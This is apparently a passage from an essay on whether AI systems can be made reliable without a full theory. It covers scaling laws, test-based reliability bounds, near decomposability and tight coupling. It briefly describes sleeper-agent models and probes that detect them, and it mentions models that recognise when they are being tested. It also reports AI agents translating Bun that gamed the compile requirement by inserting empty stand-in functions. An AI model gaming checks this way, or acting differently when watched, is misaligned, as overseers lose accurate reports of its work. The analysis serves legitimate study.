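The evidence so far doesn't clearly show whether large trained networks have a short explanation. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they see a secret trigger, and ordinary tests of behaviour can miss them. A simple probe of a model's internal activity can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, so looking inside can help even without a full explanation. But AI agents given tools for reading another model's activity were not clearly better at explaining that model than agents that could only ask it questions.

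Barez and colleagues conclude that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is still largely untested. They recommend using interpretability alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards, and stating how much of the model each analysis covered. If a team examines only the strongest tenth of a model's connections and finds no deception, it should report that it found none in those connections, not that the model contains none.

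## Engineering with partial theories

Engineers rely heavily on behavioural tests because these work even on things that nobody can explain. Engineers who lack a full theory can also use regularities they have measured, as aircraft designers did with propeller tests, or deal with a system one part at a time. They can do all this without knowing why the whole system works, but they need to know how far they can trust these substitutes.

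### Scaling laws

People who train language models can often predict a model's loss before they train it. The loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a loss of 2.3.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that this loss falls along smooth curves as networks, datasets and computing budgets grow. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) proposed a formula that researchers still use:

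L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss from having too small a network, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since even a perfect reader can't be certain of the next word.

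Researchers train many small networks and adjust the five numbers E, A, B, α and β until the formula matches the final losses. Suppose this gives E = 1.7 and exponents of 0.3, and that the other two terms are both 0.3 for some network. Ten times as many weights, or ten times as much text, would halve the corresponding term, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a team with ten times the computing budget has several options:

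| Change | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 times the weights | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.15 |
| 10 times the text | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| 3.2 times each | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2.12 |

In the 2022 paper, the formula gave 40 billion weights as the best size for a model trained with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights.

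The formula is a very short, coarse-grained theory of a whole family of networks. It describes only networks that somebody has tuned well, so *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps just the best training settings for each combination of size and data before fitting it. Its five numbers also don't carry over to other kinds of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that generate text by gradually filling it in rather than from left to right. The exponents are similar, but for a given budget these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the 2022 paper recommends, and correspondingly fewer weights.

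The formula's biggest limitation is that it doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. A lower loss means better predictions on average, but a customer wants to know whether the model can translate a contract. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. On some tasks, performance stops improving as models grow, and on a few it gets worse.

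Researchers have found two partial ways round this. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss does track ability across models of different sizes and designs, provided they all learned from the same data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict a model's scores from its losses on individual tokens. The network's predictions were on average 44 per cent better than a standard formula's across 66 tasks. But this method replaces a formula that people can read with another trained network.

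### Deriving an exponent

Engineers can extrapolate more safely from a fitted exponent if they know what determines it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two properties of the text.

The first property is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. At a distance of n tokens, the strongest correlation shrinks roughly like n^(−c). A network that has seen D tokens can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the random noise in its sample, which shrinks like 1/√D. The greatest useful distance is therefore where n^(−c) equals D^(−1/2), which gives

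n = D^(1/(2c))

The second property is how much seeing more of the preceding text helps predict the next token. With n preceding tokens visible, the remaining avoidable uncertainty shrinks roughly like n^(−γ). Substituting the greatest useful distance for n gives a loss above its minimum that shrinks like D^(−γ/(2c)), so the data exponent should be γ/(2c).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, the network should be able to use context 3.7 times further back and cut its avoidable loss by about 35 per cent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The exponents of the networks they trained agreed with both predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the range tested.

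This kind of theory explains why a rule of thumb works. It assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of any context within its range, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks. They also had to train networks to measure γ, because there are far too many possible passages to count directly. Their tests reached contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and their formula applies only when data, rather than network size, limits performance.

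Other researchers doubt that the exponents come from power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling for networks trained on random walks through a graph, even though these data have no explicit power laws. Both findings could be right if different causes produce similar curves, but an engineer would then need to know which cause applied in her case.

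### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that results like these are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. They expect it to resemble physics, with exact solutions for simplified networks, limits such as infinite width, and laws relating large-scale averages. It would not describe every weight; they compare a theory that described everything to a map as big as the world.

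One of their examples is the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½sw², where w is the distance from the bottom and s measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope is sw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5 and the network settles towards the bottom. If s = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5 and the network overshoots by more each time. The threshold is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

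When researchers train ordinary neural networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises until it is close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. Engineers can therefore use one number, chosen before training, to predict a property of a loss landscape with millions of dimensions.

Theory has also saved engineers some trial and error. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so engineers would otherwise have to search for it again with every large, expensive model. A method based on the mathematics of infinitely wide networks rescales the settings so that the best learning rate hardly changes with width. Engineers can then find it on a narrow, cheap network and use it on a wide one. Simon and colleagues admit that the mathematics doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use.

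They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that the most interesting networks are recent and that experiments on them are quick. They also argue that even if AI systems understand themselves before people do, the people overseeing AI will still need a theory they can follow. They cite steam engines and aircraft as machines that came before their theories. These examples are encouraging but, like LeCun's list, leave out machines for which no theory was ever found.

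The title overstates the evidence, though the individual results are real. Simon and colleagues themselves say that no method can yet predict scaling exponents reliably across realistic cases. They also expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and hope that mechanistic interpretability will address those. So even with a complete mechanics of learning, an engineer might be able to predict a model's loss but not whether the finished model will lie to a customer.

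### What a clean test record shows

An engineer who can't deduce how often something fails can run it many times and count. Suppose it fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. She can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies

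(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, she can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 runs of 3,000 trials would have no failures.

This is good enough for a toaster, but engineers want far lower failure rates for the computers that fly an airliner, and the same formula then requires impractically long tests. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units running day and night.

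In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA make this argument for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli also examine the two main ways engineers hoped to avoid so much testing.

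One approach was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

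The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could then test each version separately instead of testing the whole system a trillion times. This calculation, like multiplying the chances of independent conditions for a disaster, is valid only if the failures really are independent.

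John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli add that a modest amount of testing can't establish independence. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, when independence predicts once in 10 billion, engineers could test them for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

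The conclusion depends on how often a system has to act. Under the same assumptions, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, though they doubt that many real systems get so few inputs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

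### When conditions change

The bound of 3/n applies only under the conditions of the trials. Suppose a company tests a self-driving car on 3,000 journeys, 30 of them in snow, and it never fails. The company can claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent for that mixture of weather. But it has only 30 trials in snow, so the failure rate there could be as high as 10 per cent. If the company then sells the car in a city where half of all journeys are in snow, about 5 per cent of journeys could fail, 50 times the original bound.

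Something similar destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its guidance software included code from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully many times. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, so a number that had always fitted into 16 bits on Ariane 4 became too large. The guidance computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Another hundred Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, but engineers could have found it by reading the code and asking how large the number might get on Ariane 5.

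Updates cause the same problem, because a new version of a program is strictly a new system with no record. People who deliberately search for inputs that cause failures also create it, because they don't choose inputs at random. Language models routinely face both. A model that can detect when it is being tested adds a further difficulty, because the test itself then changes the conditions.

An engineer can apply old evidence to new conditions if she knows which differences matter. This takes some theory, but maybe very little. The company could apply the results of its snow-free tests to another snow-free city if it had good reason to think that snow was the only important difference.

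### Systems that come in parts

Engineers seldom have to treat a whole machine as one object. The economist Herbert Simon explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He observed that many complicated systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts within a subsystem affect one another strongly and quickly, while the subsystems affect one another only weakly and slowly.

His example was a building divided into rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The walls between rooms are thicker, and the outside walls let no heat through. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees and another has cubicles at 14 and 18. Within minutes, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 16. Over the next few hours, both rooms drift to 18.

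Someone studying the first few minutes can treat each room separately. Over several hours, they can ignore the cubicles and use one temperature for each room. Both answers are close but not exact, because a little heat always leaks through the thick walls.

Near decomposability makes the description of a system much shorter. A building with 100 rooms of ten cubicles has 1,000 cubicles, and so 499,500 pairs that could affect each other. If the building is nearly decomposable, a theorist needs to consider only the 45 pairs inside each room and the 4,950 pairs of rooms, or 9,450 in all. If the rooms are alike, she can study one and reuse the result.

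Herbert Simon thought that evolution and engineering both favour such systems, and illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he is interrupted, so he has to start again. The other builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units, so he loses only a few parts' work. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, the first finishes a watch in about one attempt in 23,000, while the second finishes a unit in nine attempts out of ten.

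The argument applies to things that somebody assembles step by step. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so the network need not form separable parts, although it may. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on cells with no wire to the output, and in ARC's 432-weight network nearly every unit mattered. OpenAI's weight-sparse models have clearer parts because the researchers removed most of the connections.

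Herbert Simon also suggested that if important systems exist that are complex but not hierarchical, people may largely fail to notice or understand them. If so, the systems science has explained are a biased sample, as are the inventions described in textbooks.

### Tight coupling

Dividing a system into parts becomes dangerous when the parts affect one another in ways that nobody expected. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such cases in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they were coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other along paths that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop the sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department rarely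 does quick damage to another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow rated nuclear power plants high on both properties.

He began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators inferred from other instruments that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Each fault was ordinary and each device could be understood by itself, but the operators had no theory of how they interacted and very little time to develop one.

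Perrow argued that accidents like this are bound to happen occasionally in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Late in the design of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, engineers added a piece of metal as a safety measure. In 1966 it came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

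Other researchers, including Todd La Porte's group at Berkeley, replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and fast but have very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting small mistakes. Perrow's two scales are also hard to measure before an accident, which makes his theory difficult to test. But it identifies one way a system can be incomprehensible during an accident, even though people understand every component and have plenty of time to study the system afterwards.

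Samuel Arbesman argues in *Overcomplicated* (2016) that many technologies are already too complicated for any one person to understand fully. Engineers build new systems on top of old ones, connect systems that were once separate, and keep adding rules for exceptions. Tax software, for example, has to handle every special case in the tax code. Arbesman recommends that engineers study such systems the way field biologists study wildlife, by collecting examples of odd behaviour and making small changes to see what happens. Netflix has done this with a program that switches off its servers at random during working hours, so that engineers are at work when it exposes a weakness.

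A system that no single person understands may still have a compressed theory, and a group of people may even hold that theory between them. A hundred engineers may each understand one part and know what the neighbouring parts are meant to do. This works if the system is nearly decomposable. If it isn't, a fault can arise between two parts, and even competent experts on each part may not recognise it.

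### Code that nobody has read

Some artefacts are poorly understood only because nobody has taken the time to study them. This is increasingly true of software written by AI systems, which can produce code far faster than people can read it.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the work took 11 days. At its peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) checked part of this account by searching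 the Claude Code program on his computer, where he found the names of 563 Rust files from the new version.

The change added just over a million lines. A person who read 200 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read them once. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself, comparing it with the original, but he relied mainly on the reviewing agents and on Bun's existing tests. These tests make more than a million separate checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

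The agents could also satisfy the tests in unhelpful ways. When Sumner told them to get every part to compile, they started putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

After the Rust version of Bun had passed every test, users and developers still found 19 faults that the Zig version didn't have. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does something different. For example, one line ran a step and checked that its result was right. In Zig, the step inside the check always runs. In Rust, the kind of check that the agents used is left out of the finished program, along with everything inside it, so the program lost a step it needed. Another fault reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, because an agent had put in a temporary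 figure that nobody replaced.

Bun's developers chose the checks, often after finding particular bugs, and didn't draw them at random from what users do. We therefore can't use the 3/n rule to infer from a million passed checks that the program fails less than three times in a million.

Each of the 19 faults can be explained in a few sentences to any programmer who knows both languages. So the new code had a compressed theory all along, and finding the relevant part took ordinary debugging. Sumner also says the translation is close enough to the original that anyone who understood the Zig version will understand the Rust one. Bun is a favourable case because its developers already had a theory of the program and the agents kept the program's structure.

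In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important product of programming is the theory in the programmers' heads, which lets them explain why each part of a program is as it is and see how to change it. He described a team that took over another group's compiler. The team had the full code and documentation, but still proposed changes that would have ruined the design. The original developers spotted the problem at once. On this view, understanding a program requires reading its code, but that may not be enough. If agents write a program from scratch, there might be no person who holds the theory behind it.

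An experiment published by Anthropic in January 2026 gives some support to this worry. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete a task using a Python library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, and afterwards scored 50 per cent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. The study was small and measured what people learned in about an hour, so it can't show how well experienced teams understand code they maintain for years.

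Unread code and trained weights present different problems. Someone who doubts a function in Bun can open the file, where the names, comments and resemblance to the old version will help her understand it. Lillicrap and Kording could read every weight of their networks, but learned almost nothing from them about how the networks recognised a cat. More readers would solve the problem of unread code if anybody paid for them, but nobody knows whether they would be enough to explain trained weights.

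### Whether reliability needs a theory

People relied on horses, dogs and yeast for thousands of years without knowing any biology. They learned from experience what to expect, and bred from the animals that behaved well. Engineers arguably trust mechanics because of experience too, since the structures they design with it stay up. If a theory's authority comes from its record of success, then a long enough record should justify the same trust without a theory.

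A theory can also mislead. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State knew how to calculate the effects of its weight and of a steady wind. Their calculations left out how a moving deck can draw energy from the wind, and in November 1940, four months after it opened, the bridge twisted until it broke apart.

Engineers can also protect themselves against a device they don't understand by adding a simple one that they do. A fuse stops an appliance from drawing too much current whether or not anybody knows what is wrong with it, so the engineer needs a theory only of the fuse. Someone who accepts all this could reasonably conclude that tests, experience and good safeguards are enough, and that people want a theory of neural networks mostly out of curiosity.

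But each of these examples depends on knowing something about what stays the same. Horses are reliable partly because each generation is much like the last, whereas companies may replace a language model after a few months with one that has no track record. A fuse works because the danger is a large current, which a thin wire can detect, but nobody has an equally simple device for detecting bad legal advice. At Tacoma, the record of earlier bridges was as misleading as the theory, because the new bridge's deck was much narrower and more flexible than theirs.

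Engineers have more need of even a partial theory when failures must be very rare, because they can't test for long enough to show that they are. No manufacturer can test an airliner for 3 billion hours, so engineers test the parts and use what they know about loads, wear and the independence of failures to work out the risk for the whole. Without that knowledge, they could claim only what they had observed under the conditions they had tested.

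Engineers can build reliable things without a full theory, but to go beyond what they have tested, they need a partial theory that explains why the old evidence still applies. This theory can be very modest. Durand and Lesley could apply tests of a three-foot model to a nine-foot propeller of the same shape because they knew which ratio had to match, even though they couldn't calculate the flow of air around either. Nobody has a comparable rule for which differences between a language model's tests and its later use can be safely ignored.
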